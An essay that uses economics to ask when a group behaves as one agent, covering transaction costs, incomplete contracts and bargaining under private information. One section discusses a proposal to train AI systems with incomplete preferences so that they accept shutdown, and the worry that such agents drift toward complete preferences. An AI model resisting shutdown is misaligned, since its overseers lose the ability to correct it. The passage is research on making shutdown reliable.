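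In the market where Alice and Bob refuse 21,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, their division of the goods corresponds to equal weights in this construction. The sum of their utilities is highest when Alice has two-thirds of the peppers and one-third of the mushrooms. That maximum equals 1.5 times (log₁₀ P + log₁₀ M) plus a constant, where P and M are the total quantities. Carol ranks totals in the same order, and she accepts the offer.

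Alice and Bob can do what Carol does if they agree early enough. Suppose they expect either this offer or its mirror image, 21,000 mushrooms for 10,000 peppers, with equal probability. If they accept the first and keep dividing each good in the same proportions, Alice gains 0.161 units of utility and Bob loses 0.145. Under the second, their results are reversed. Each therefore expects to gain 0.008 by agreeing in advance to accept whichever offer comes. If they waited until they knew which offer it was, the loser would veto it. A complete market would let them reach the same result by trading claims that pay out under one offer or the other.

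The resulting agent depends on how wealth was divided at the start. If Alice's weight were three times Bob's, the pair's utility function would be proportional to 7 log₁₀ P + 5 log₁₀ M, so the pair would value peppers more. Maliar and Maliar stress that Constantinides's representative consumer stands for the economy at only one set of weights. Gorman's condition is stronger because it requires the same preferences over totals at every set of weights.

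Even when people's weights are fixed, their shares can change with the total to be divided. Cochrane's lecture notes, *Aggregation, risk sharing, and pareto optimality*, give an example with two equally weighted people, one twice as risk-averse as the other. When there are 6 units to divide, the more cautious person gets 2 and the other gets 4. When there is only 0.75 of a unit, the cautious person gets 0.5 and the other gets 0.25. This works like insurance for the cautious person, who accepts a smaller share when there is plenty in exchange for a larger share when there is little.

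When markets are incomplete, people share risk as far as the available assets allow, but they cannot insure against everything, so the ratios of their marginal utilities can change. Cochrane notes that if wealth happens to shift towards less cautious people, the market as a whole becomes less risk-averse. Missing contracts can therefore produce the kind of hidden state that Wentworth first saw in markets.

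The pizza contract also corresponds to a set of weights. If David's scores have a weight of 2/3 and John's a weight of 1/3, pepperoni and anchovy tie at 7/3, mushroom gets 4/3, sausage gets 4 and cheese gets 0. A single agent with these scores could behave like the pair under either outcome of David's draw. But bargaining determines John and David's weights, whereas in a competitive market the weights follow from what people own and the prices they face.

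Wentworth and Lorell jokingly ask economists who say that real markets have no representative agent, "why aren't you rich yet?" A third party, they argue, could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that large gains are available at little cost, but not to anyone who thinks that the contracts would cost more than they are worth. It also doesn't contradict results such as Gorman's or Jackson and Yariv's, which concern stricter kinds of representative agent. Complete contracts give a market one utility function at one set of weights, but its preferences could still change if the distribution of wealth changed.

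### Groups that plan ahead without a contract

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they accept being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell wrote up the argument partly because of this proposal. If an agent with incomplete preferences tends to complete them, it may lose the incompleteness that the proposal depends on.

Thornley's main objection is that the argument covers only the shortsighted veto. He proposes an alternative rule, Caprice, which forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. The group may choose any of the remaining sequences. In the vendor example, John and David hold mushroom. If they know that both swaps are coming, Caprice forbids them to keep it but allows them to end with either anchovy or pepperoni.

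Thornley extended the rule by having the agent compare lotteries, so that it covers uncertain offers, which Wentworth considers the usual case. Suppose there is only a 30 per cent chance that the vendor will follow up with pepperoni. If the pair take the anchovy and accept pepperoni if it comes, John's expected utility is 1.6, compared with 2 if they keep mushroom. The rule lets them keep mushroom, and given what they knew, that isn't a mistake even if the vendor turns out to have pepperoni.

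Thornley presents this as a dilemma. If the agent sees an opportunity, it can take it without completing its preferences, and if it doesn't see the opportunity, missing it gives it no reason to change them. He also describes cases in which completing a preference wouldn't help. Suppose choosing A loses the chance of an improved A half the time, and choosing B loses the chance of an improved B the other half. Whichever the agent commits to, it will be wrong half the time. Wentworth replies that in such examples the agent is merely indifferent to completing its preferences and has no reason to keep them incomplete.

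Thornley is right that planning can prevent the losses that vetoes cause, but planning one evening at a time misses other gains. On the evening with three random offers, David expects 3.200 and John expects 2.816 if the pair follows David's ranking throughout. If they follow John's ranking, David expects 2.864 and John expects 3.200. Caprice permits both plans, because no other plan is at least as good for both men and better for one. If they tossed a coin each evening to choose between these plans, David would average 3.032 and John 3.008. Both would do better by always ranking pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which gives David 3.056 and John 3.104.

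If the pair applied Caprice to all their evenings together, the rule would forbid the coin toss. More generally, if members can randomise, any plan that they cannot improve for everyone maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. A group that plans far enough ahead therefore behaves much like a group with a contract. But it must keep to the plan, and that may itself require a binding agreement when members' interests conflict.

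In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalizes the case for planning. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent takes the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage, and picks any of the rest. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty and with incomplete preferences, so incompleteness alone doesn't force an agent to waste opportunities.

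Petersen also considers whether repeated choices will gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect he calls trammelling. He concludes that they will do so only to a limited extent. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was equally free to walk towards the water. He proves that some choices will always remain arbitrary, even if new and unforeseen options keep appearing, provided that the agent's ability to compare options is transitive. The pizza pair fails that condition because it can compare anchovy with sausage, and sausage with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom.

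Wentworth was not persuaded that this avoids the problem. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling still happens, but all at once. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a complete ranking, because the same agent might choose differently if offered the same options again. They are partly talking about different things, since Wentworth is describing what the agent does after choosing a plan and Petersen is describing what it was free to choose beforehand.

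Freedom to choose either option is harmless for Petersen's agent, which doesn't mind which one it gets and can leave the choice to chance. But whenever John and David could settle on either pepperoni or anchovy, John wants pepperoni and David wants anchovy, so each has a reason to bargain over the choice.

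## How transaction costs leave a group short of one agent

John and David have a reason to bargain, but bargaining takes time, and each man must trust the other to keep his word. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, though they disagree about how much the term covers.

### Two meanings of the term

Allen (1999), in *Transaction Costs*, traces the disagreement to two bodies of research. The narrow definition, which he calls neoclassical, covers the costs of transferring property rights, such as finding a trading partner, inspecting the goods, drawing up papers and paying a broker. Economists who use it treat these costs much like a transport charge or a tax on trade. The broad definition covers the costs of establishing and maintaining property rights, where a property right is the ability to make choices about a good freely. These include the costs of guarding against theft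 and checking that a partner does what he promised, so they arise inside a firm or a household as well as in a market. An economy consisting of one giant firm would have no transaction costs in the narrow sense but might have enormous ones in the broad sense.

The broad definition also includes losses that nobody is billed for. Suppose an insurer can't see how careful a homeowner is with fire, so it sells her a policy with a deductible to give her a reason to stay careful. The insurer spends nothing on watching her, but she goes without full cover she would have paid for, and Allen counts the missing cover as a transaction cost.

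Analyzing groups requires the broad definition of transaction costs, because members can fail to keep an agreement as well as fail to make one. The broad definition is also easier to apply too widely than the narrow one, which causes problems later.

### Why it shouldn't matter who starts with what

Ronald Coase wrote about the cost of using markets in 1937, but his best-known argument comes from a 1960 article, "The Problem of Social Cost". In Allen's statement of the resulting Coase theorem, the allocation of resources is independent of the distribution of property rights when there are no transaction costs. The version given earlier was only that the outcome would be efficient. Allen's version adds that the outcome won't depend on the starting point, and this independence is one of the marks of a single agent.

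Suppose a workshop's noise costs the doctor next door $60 a day, and the workshop could silence its machines for $40 a day. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the workshop silences the machines, since buying his consent would cost at least $60. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the doctor pays it something between $40 and $60 to stop. The machines are silent in both cases, and the right determines only who pays. (This assumes that quiet is worth the same to the doctor whether or not he owns the right to it. A large enough change in his wealth could alter that.)

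Now suppose that reaching and policing an agreement costs $25 a day. If the doctor has the right, the workshop still silences its machines, because it can do so without consulting him. If the workshop has the right, the noise continues, because an agreement would gain the two of them only $20. Someone watching the pair would conclude that it prefers quiet when it starts with quiet and noise when it starts with noise.

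### A group that takes only large steps

The same kind of cost can leave a group with strongly incomplete preferences even when its members agree about everything. Suppose a group can hold one of three allocations, A, B or C, worth $10, $10.60 and $11.20 in total. The members can divide any gain as they like, but each agreement to switch costs the group $1. They will move from A to C, which gains them $1.20, but not from A to B or from B to C, since each of those moves gains only 60 cents. The group therefore prefers C to A but does not rank B against either. No utility function can represent these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and C, while C would need a higher utility than A.

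The psychologist Duncan Luce described this pattern in perception in 1956 and called it a semiorder. A person may be unable to taste the difference between two cups of coffee with nearly the same amount of sugar, or between the second cup and a slightly sweeter third, yet easily tell the first from the third. The group's threshold comes from transaction costs rather than the limits of the palate.

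These gaps can exist even when every member of the group likes B better than A and C better than B, whereas the gap between anchovy and pepperoni exists because John and David rank them in opposite ways. A veto committee could behave the same way as this group if one member ranked the allocations B, A, C from worst to best and another ranked them A, C, B, but nobody in the actual group has to hold either ranking.

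This group switches only when the switch adds more than it costs, so no swindler can drain it, but it can miss a sure gain. If a vendor will exchange A for B and later B for C, and the members negotiate each swap separately, they refuse the first and stay at $10. A single agreement covering both swaps would have left them with $10.20 after its cost. Allen notes that fixed costs tend to bunch transactions together for this reason. The pizza contract gains each diner 0.048 points an evening, so it is not worth signing for one evening if the transaction cost to either diner is higher than that. If one signature covered a hundred evenings, it would be worth up to 4.8 points to each.

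### How much a fixed cost destroys

The size of the loss is easy to work out for a buyer and a seller who know each other's valuations. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Let g be the buyer's valuation minus the seller's, which is what the two would gain from a free trade. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, and the probability density of any positive g is 1 − g. If an agreement costs k, they trade only when g is greater than k, so their expected net gain is

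∫ₖ¹ (g − k)(1 − g) dg = (1 − k)³/6.

With no cost this is 1/6, or about 0.167. The table divides that sum into what the pair keeps, what it spends on agreements, and what it loses by not trading:

| Cost of an agreement (k) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net gain | 0.1667 | 0.1215 | 0.0853 | 0.0208 |
| Spent on agreements | 0 | 0.0405 | 0.0640 | 0.0625 |
| Lost through trades not made | 0 | 0.0047 | 0.0173 | 0.0833 |
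| Share of worthwhile trades missed | 0% | 19% | 36% | 75% |

When k is 0.1, the pair misses 19 per cent of the trades that would have benefited both sides, but these are the least valuable trades and account for only about 3 per cent of the possible gains. The pair therefore seems much less like one agent when judged by the number of refusals than by the gains lost. For small costs, the loss from missed trades is roughly k²/2, so halving the cost cuts that loss to about a quarter. Most of the damage from a small cost comes from the money spent on agreements that do go ahead, which makes the members poorer without making their choices inconsistent.

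### Promises about the future

A fixed fee is the simplest transaction cost, but agreements about the future bring others. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts write that if planning and contracting were complete and costless, the parties to a contract would afterwards "act as one". Following Oliver Williamson, they explain why real contracts fall short. People can't anticipate everything, and it is often cheaper to deal with a problem when it arises than to plan for it. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and adding fine distinctions can create more disputes. Courts can enforce only terms whose conditions they can verify.

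Gaps in a contract expose whoever invests first to hold-up. Suppose a supplier could spend $6 million on a plant that makes parts for a single customer, and the parts are worth $10 million to that customer and nothing to anyone else. Once the plant exists, the supplier can't recover the $6 million, so the two bargain over the whole $10 million. If they split it equally, the supplier loses $1 million. A supplier who foresees this won't build, and the pair gives up a joint gain of $4 million. In a well-known account of the 1920s car industry, this is why Fisher Body refused to put its plants next to those of its customer, General Motors.

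Milgrom and Roberts reply that hold-up threatens only the division of the gains, provided that bargaining over immediate steps is free. In the example, the customer could pay $3 million towards the plant at the outset, and each side would end up $2 million ahead. Their general proof works backwards from the later date, when free bargaining leads the parties to whatever actions are then best for the two of them together. Both foresee this at the earlier date, so they can agree on the investment with the largest total payoff and use a cash payment to settle who gets what. A series of short agreements therefore does as well as a complete long-term contract, and members of a group don't need to plan for every contingency. The result requires members to share beliefs about the future, to care only about expected money, and to be able to contract on what each of them does now.

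The last condition often fails, because effort is hard to see. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, considers a research unit working on an innovation for one user. Suppose success would be worth $10 million to the user, and the effort needed for a probability e of success costs the unit $10e² million. Their joint gain is highest at e = 0.5, where it is $2.5 million. If the unit will own the innovation, it expects to bargain for half its value, so it works only hard enough to reach e = 0.25, and the joint gain is $1.875 million. If the user will own the innovation, the unit expects nothing and makes no effort. Ownership therefore affects what gets produced as well as who profits, contrary to the Coase theorem. An advance payment doesn't help, because the unit would keep the money whether it worked or not.

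A higher price of $8 million for a successful innovation would raise e to 0.4 and the joint gain to $2.4 million, but the two can't make an enforceable agreement to pay it. Nobody can describe the innovation in advance, and a court can't tell a useful one from a useless one. The user can therefore turn down the finished work, pretend that it has no value, and bargain the price down to $5 million. The higher price would hold if the two could bind themselves never to renegotiate after a refusal. Because they remain free to make a mutually beneficial deal later, they can't make a better one now. Free bargaining at every moment is therefore not enough to make a pair act as one agent, since the members also need to be able to give up some of that freedom.

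Tirole doubts that unforeseen events can explain as much as economists have used them to explain. Models of incomplete contracts usually assume that the parties can calculate the payoffs from their choices, even though they can't say what events will produce those payoffs. He argues that such parties could write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the descriptions of the events later. He and Eric Maskin proved that under certain conditions this works as well as describing everything at the start. Roughly, when two situations have the same payoffs, the parties must have no reason to insure one another against the difference between them, and that difference must not be evidence of how hard anyone worked. The conditions are stricter when the parties can renegotiate.

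He is equally cautious about models that charge a fixed cost for every contingency in a contract. Under such a model, a promise to keep someone's real wage constant would be infinitely costly because it covers every possible price level, yet it takes only a line to write. If members are fully rational, then, a lack of foresight explains little by itself. The explanation has to include limited reasoning or an inability to rule out renegotiation.

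Some contracts omit events that anyone could foresee and describe. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More Is Less* (2024), point out that few contracts in 2020 had a clause about pandemics, and that they know of no rush to add such clauses since. Their explanation is that a clause about one event gives people something to argue from in another. Suppose a buyer may need an extra component, and three situations could bring this about:

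| Situation | Value to buyer | Cost to seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 |

A court can tell that either situation 1 or 2 has occurred, but not which, and it can't verify situation 3. Suppose also that both people think an equal split is fair. If the contract doesn't mention the component, they will agree on a price of 45 in situation 3 without ill feeling.

Suppose the buyer and seller add a clause setting a price of 8 in the first two situations. If situation 3 occurs, the seller still thinks 45 is fair. The buyer reasons that the seller would have supplied the component at a loss of 1 in situation 2. The gain from trade is 6 larger in situation 3, so he adds half of that and thinks the seller deserves a profit of 2, which means a price of 42. Whatever price they choose in situation 3, at least one of them feels cheated and retaliates by doing the rest of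 the job grudgingly. No other price in the clause would bring their claims closer together, so the pair is better off without the clause even though it costs nothing to write.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find the opposite when people already disagree sharply about what is fair. The extra argument then does little further harm, and the clause prevents a quarrel in the situations it covers. How much a group should put in writing therefore depends partly on how its members see one another's claims, and a more complete contract doesn't always bring the group closer to acting as one agent.

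### Why firms exist, and why there isn't just one

In his 1937 article, Coase asked why firms employ managers to coordinate production if prices can do it. His answer was that using prices is costly, because people have to discover what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. An employer who can tell people what to do avoids some of that cost. Firms therefore replace markets only where direction costs less than using prices.

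Williamson named three features of the dealings that most need an elaborate arrangement. The parties have assets that would lose value outside the relationship, like the supplier's plant. They are uncertain about what they will need to do, and they deal often enough to spread the cost of setting up a procedure. A simple contract will do for a standard product at an agreed price. As the stakes, the uncertainty and the number of transactions grow, the parties have more reason to appoint an arbitrator or merge.

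Milgrom and Roberts focus on bargaining itself. They describe a game in which two people each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands total a dollar or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Most people would ask for 50 cents, but real disputes seldom have such an obvious solution. If each demands the whole dollar, both get nothing, and neither could do better by changing his own demand alone. So rational people can fail to agree even when they know everything relevant. When the bargainers are a buyer and a supplier, adding a second supplier who competes for the buyer's business removes almost all of these failures.

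People also spend money on haggling that does nothing for the group. In 1980, De Beers supplied more than 80 per cent of the world diamond market. It offered each invited buyer a box of stones at a fixed price, and it stopped inviting those who refused. If buyers had been free to choose, they would have examined stones they would never cut, and De Beers would have had to examine the stones just as closely to avoid underpricing them. The fixed offer saved both sides this work, which would have added little to their joint gain because that gain hardly depended on which buyer got which stone.

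Milgrom and Roberts argue that a manager who has the power to intervene can't credibly promise to use it only when she should. They use this to explain why, if authority saves so much, one enormous firm doesn't run everything and leave its divisions alone except when a central decision would improve matters. A manager's employees know things she needs to know, and her decisions affect them, so they have a reason to lobby her. They may hide bad news or polish their credentials when they should be working. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs, which include the time spent lobbying, the bad decisions it produces, and the inefficiency caused by rules that limit it. A firm that promotes by seniority, for instance, gives employees less to lobby for but will sometimes promote the wrong person.

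They illustrate this with the American conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34 per cent of Houston's managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. The paper suggests that other divisions may have envied Houston's pay, or that Tenneco's executives may have thought they could cut it safely. This is an interpretation of one case, but it shows why a firm with one person at the top still isn't a single agent, since even a person who decides alone relies on what people with other aims choose to tell her.

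### Counting the cost as part of the outcome

One could accept all of this and still deny that the group with three allocations falls short of one agent. If an agreement costs $1, the members at A are choosing between $10 if they stay, $9.60 if they move to B and $10.20 if they move to C, so they move to C. At B they stay, because $10.60 is more than the $10.20 they would get by moving to C. Each choice maximises total value minus the cost of agreement. Once that cost is counted as part of the outcome, the group passes up nothing better and has a valid utility function. A single person who found switching a nuisance would behave in the same way.

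Soares similarly included the owners of the peppers in the description of the outcome, and the new description is reasonable here too. Whether the group falls short depends on what one compares it with. Allen reports the economist Steven Cheung's remark that transaction costs are those that do not exist in a Robinson Crusoe world. Crusoe has to haul timber and find out where the fish are, and he may think about both for a long time, but he needs nobody's consent until Friday arrives. If the $1 pays for moving furniture, Crusoe would also have to pay it, and the group does as well as one agent could. If it pays for lawyers to settle terms among the members, Crusoe could go from A to B, and from B to C, without paying. In that case the group is still a consistent maximiser, but it ends up $1 worse off than Crusoe if it starts at A, and 60 cents worse off if it starts at B.

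Under this reply, the group is still coherent when its members share the cost in whatever way suits them jointly, but often they can't. In the earlier example, the pizza contract was worth 4.8 cents to David and 9.6 cents to John. If signing it costs each man 6 cents, the total gain of 14.4 cents exceeds the total cost of 12, so a single maximiser who faced the same costs would sign. But David refuses, because he would lose 1.2 cents. John could pay him 2 cents to sign, but that would require another agreement, which has its own cost.

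The objection also fails for hold-up, and for two people who each demand the whole dollar. The two people don't spend the dollar on anything. They lose it because of how each expects the other to behave, and a single agent in their place would have kept it. Calling the lost dollar a transaction cost and saying that the pair maximised what remained doesn't save the objection, because the same reasoning would defend any failure, including a failure to notice the dollar.

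### Does the idea explain too much?

Milgrom and Roberts call the general theory of transaction costs "too vague to be useful", because whenever an arrangement looks wasteful, a defender can say that the observer has overlooked some cost. The same worry arose earlier about the claim that free bargaining makes a group act as one agent. Allen quotes the legal scholar Pierre Schlag, who warned that a very broad definition of transaction costs risks making the Coase theorem true by definition, while a very narrow one can make it false.

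Allen answers that economists do test particular hypotheses about transaction costs, which they couldn't do if the idea were empty. Most of these studies check whether firms choose different arrangements when assets are more specialised or results are harder to measure. Attempts to measure the costs directly are rarer. Wallis and North estimated in 1986 that transacting had grown from 25 to 40 per cent of the American economy between 1870 and 1970, but a critic showed that drawing the line between transacting and producing slightly differently would change the answer. Masten, Meehan and Snyder did better by studying only naval shipbuilding, where they put the cost of organising the work at 14 per cent of total costs. They also estimated that choosing the wrong arrangement could raise this cost by as much as 70 per cent.

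Allen's answer is convincing for hypotheses of this kind, but it doesn't justify every use of the idea. The group with three allocations would be easy to test given an independent estimate of its transaction costs. If each agreement costs $1, the group should make every switch that gains more than $1 and none that gains less. If it turned down a gain of $2 but accepted one of 50 cents, with the same people and paperwork, transaction costs alone couldn't explain its choices.

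### When costly agreements help

In a group of three or more, lowering transaction costs may not bring the group closer to acting as one agent, as it did in the earlier cases. Udvari (2018), in *When Transaction Costs Restore Efficiency*, models people who take turns proposing agreements to one another. Everyone who joins an agreement gets an equal share of what it yields, and nobody can leave it or add to it later.

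Suppose any two of three people can earn $20 together, all three can earn $29, and nobody can earn anything alone. If agreements are free, two people will form a pair and get $10 each, because a three-way split would give them only $9.67. The third person gets nothing, and the group earns $9 less than it could. Now suppose that any agreement, whatever its size, costs $3. Members of a pair would get $8.50 each and members of a group of three would get $8.67 each, so all three join. Together they have $26 after the cost, instead of the $20 earned when agreements were free. The cost makes excluding someone less attractive because the remaining members would each have to pay a larger share of it.

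The effect doesn't depend entirely on equal shares. When agreements are free, any division of the $29 leaves some pair with less than the $20 it could earn by breaking away. When agreements cost $3, a pair can earn only $17 by breaking away, and an equal division of the remaining $26 gives every pair more than that.

Udvari's other case involves free-riding. Suppose three people would get $5 each if they all agreed to contribute to something that benefits everyone, and $2 each with no agreement. If one stays out and the other two agree between themselves, those two get $2.50 each and the outsider gets $6. Somebody therefore stays out, and the total is $11. If an agreement costs $1.50, the remaining two would get only $1.75 each, less than the $2 they get without one, so they won't make one. The third person can no longer free-ride on their agreement, so he joins, and the three have $13.50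 after paying the cost.

Udvari concludes that policymakers should be careful about reducing transaction costs where small groups might form and exclude others. His examples show that removing one obstacle to bargaining can make things worse while other obstacles remain. They are weaker evidence against the idea that free bargaining leads to unity, because his model doesn't let people reopen an agreement, an assumption he describes as crucial. Once two people have formed a pair to earn $20, all three could still gain by admitting the third and sharing the extra $9, and only that rule prevents them from doing so.

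## How private information blocks agreements inside a group

In Udvari's examples, everyone knows what each agreement is worth to everyone else. Members of real groups often know this only about themselves, and that can prevent a deal even when bargaining is free. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, describe a seller who would part with an object for $48 and a buyer who would pay $52. If both know these figures, a mediator can propose $50, and they will trade. But if each knows only his own figure, both may hold out for a better price. The buyer believes that the seller would accept something between $25 and $55, so he holds out for less than $50. The seller believes that the buyer would pay something between $45 and $75, so he holds out for more. Holding out is reasonable for each of them, because giving in would hand the other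 most of the expected gain. If both do it, however, they lose the $4 they would have gained between them by trading.

### Why members misreport

Suppose the mediator asks the buyer and the seller for their valuations. If the buyer's figure is higher, the buyer buys the object at the price halfway between the two figures. As in the earlier example of a costly agreement, each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other.

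Suppose a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 faces an honest seller. If the buyer is honest too, he has an 80 per cent chance of trading, at an average price of 0.6, so his expected gain is 0.16. If he reports a valuation of 0.53, his chance of trading falls to 53 per cent, but the average price falls to 0.4, so his expected gain rises to 0.21.

The seller has the same reason to exaggerate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, cite an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, in which neither person can do better by changing his own strategy. A seller with valuation s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with valuation b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.6, the buyer offers 0.617 and the seller asks for 0.65, so they don't trade and a gain of 0.2 is lost. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds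 the seller's by at least 1/4.

Other rules, such as making offers in turn or hiring an arbitrator, might do better. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check every possible procedure separately. For any procedure and the strategies people use in equilibrium, a mediator could ask each person for his valuation in confidence, work out what he would have done under the original procedure, and carry out the result. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained in the original procedure by acting like a person with a different valuation, so his original strategy wasn't his best. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has the same results as some incentive-compatible procedure, one in which each member does best by reporting truthfully.

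In the honest equivalent of the halfway-price game, the two people trade if b exceeds s by at least 1/4, at a price of (b + s + 1/2)/3. Both tell the truth, but they make the same trades as before because the mediator shades their offers for them.

Lecture notes from Ohio State University point out that the principle assumes that running the new procedure costs nothing and that the mediator will stick to the rules even after learning everyone's valuation. The second assumption is strong. A mediator who hears 0.8 and 0.6 knows that a trade would gain the pair 0.2, and may want to arrange it even if the rules forbid it. If people expected him to do so, they would no longer report honestly.

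### Why no procedure captures every gain

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to prove that no procedure captures every gain from trade between such a buyer and seller. Their theorem assumes that both people care only about their average gain and that each regards the other's valuation as random and independent of his own. Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Taking part is voluntary, so either person will walk away if, knowing his own valuation, he expects to lose. Nobody outside the pair contributes money. Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible procedure always gives the object to whoever values it more.

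The reason is that a buyer will report his valuation honestly only if he gains at least as much as he would by lying. A buyer with a valuation of 0.61 could report 0.60. He would then do as well as a buyer whose valuation really is 0.60, plus an extra 0.01 whenever he got the object. A buyer's expected gain must therefore rise with his valuation, at a rate equal to his chance of getting the object.

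If every worthwhile trade goes ahead in the uniform example, a buyer with valuation b gets the object with probability b. For him to report his valuation honestly, his expected gain must be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the two together need an average gain of at least 1/3, but the trades produce an average of only 1/6.

The pair must therefore give up some trades. Suppose they trade only if b exceeds s by at least d. Their average gain is then (1 − d)²(1 + 2d)/6, and they need (1 − d)³/3 to stay honest:

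| Smallest gap at which they trade (d) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worthwhile trades made | 100% | 81% | 56% | 25% |
| Average gain from trade | 0.1667 | 0.1620 | 0.1406 | 0.0833 |
| Amount needed for honesty | 0.3333 | 0.2430 | 0.1406 | 0.0417 |

Trades with a small gap gain the pair little, so ruling them out reduces the average gain only slightly, while the amount needed to keep both sides honest falls quickly. The average gain and that amount are equal when d is 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the full 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure beats this, including procedures that don't use a fixed gap. The halfway-price game is therefore as good as any rule can be for this pair.

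### How the loss compares with a transaction cost

When valuations were known and each agreement cost k, the expected net gain was (1 − k)³/6. This equals 9/64 when k is about 0.055 (where (1 − k)³ = 27/32). Private information therefore reduces the pair's expected gain as much as a fee of 0.055 on every agreement would. That fee is about a sixth of the average gain from a worthwhile trade.

The two frictions lead to different behaviour, though. The pair would miss 11 per cent of worthwhile trades with the fee, but misses 44 per cent with private information. Nearly all of its loss with the fee would be money spent on agreements, whereas with private information it spends nothing on them. An observer who saw only which trades went ahead would guess that the pair faced a fee of 0.25, since that would block the same trades. But a fee of 0.25 would leave the pair with an average of 0.07, half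 of what it gets with private information. The observer therefore needs a separate estimate of the cost of agreements to tell which friction is at work.

Private information also makes the outcome depend on who owns the object at first. If the same rule applies whichever of the two owns it, the object stays with its first owner whenever their valuations differ by less than 1/4, which happens 44 per cent of the time.

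The Ohio State notes suggest treating private information as a transaction cost that invalidates the Coase theorem. This fits the broad definition of a transaction cost, but private information and ordinary bargaining costs have different remedies. Cheaper lawyers and quicker negotiations would not help this pair, because its loss comes from the missed trade rather than from bargaining expenses.

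### Limits of the theorem

The theorem needs valuations that can fall anywhere in an interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they make every worthwhile trade, and neither has a reason to lie. This arrangement fails if every valuation in between has even a small chance of occurring.

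Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question the assumption that people care only about their average monetary gain. They find that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if changes in wealth affect their preferences strongly enough. They also argue that realistic levels of risk aversion allow efficient trade even when the two people know quite different things. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about a couple selling a house than about two large firms, which have less reason to fear a single loss.

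The theorem also depends on members' valuations being independent. If one member's valuation is evidence about another's, the group can check their reports against each other. In theory, it then has to pay members almost nothing to report honestly, provided that they hardly mind risk. The theorem covers only one object, while members of a household or firm usually bargain over several. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study the smallest such case, with two people and two assets, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

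In all these examples, each person knows what the object is worth to himself. Trade can fail more completely when one person knows something that affects what the object is worth to the other. In 1970, George Akerlof described this problem, now called adverse selection, using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

Private information can also block agreements inside a firm. Suppose a manager offers to transfer employees to another department, where each would be worth 50 per cent more. Only she knows each employee's value to her, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. If the other department offers $60,000 per employee, she will transfer only those worth less than that to her. They are worth $30,000 to her on average, and therefore $45,000 to the other department, which loses an average of $15,000 per transfer. Any other positive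 price would also lead to an average loss, so no transfers take place, even though each would benefit the firm.

Publishing information about quality can reduce this problem, according to an open textbook's section on the *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*. But a bargain between one buyer and one seller can still fail when the buyer knows exactly what he is getting, because neither knows how much the other values the good.

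### Outside money and shared ownership

An outsider could make every worthwhile trade possible by paying the difference between what the pair must receive to be honest and what it gains from trading. In the uniform example, this subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire gain from trade and is more than six times the 0.026 lost to private information. The pair keeps the money, so it isn't wasted, but few groups have anyone willing to provide it.

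An outsider who wants a profit will make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls all trade between a buyer and a seller earns the most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least 1/2 higher than the seller's. The pair then makes a quarter of its worthwhile trades, and the broker keeps half of the gains from those trades.

Sometimes a group can solve the problem by changing who owns what. The Ohio State notes describe two people who each own half of the object, with valuations between 0 and 1 as before. Both report their valuations, and whoever reports the higher figure buys the other's half for a third of that figure. A person who exaggerates risks paying too much, and one who understates risks selling for too little. Neither knows whether he will buy or sell, so these risks balance and both do best by telling the truth. The object always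 goes to the person who values it more, and whatever his valuation, each expects to do better than if he had kept his half.

Who owns what at the start therefore affects how much the pair gains, as with Tirole's research unit. Two partners who own a business jointly may find it easier to act as one agent than two people who each own a different part of it. But a group can't always choose its starting point. If one person owns everything, he would have to sell half first, and private information affects that sale too.

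### Agreeing before anyone knows

Members can also make an agreement before they learn their valuations. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a procedure, now called the expected-externality mechanism, in which each person's payment reflects the average effect of his report on the others.

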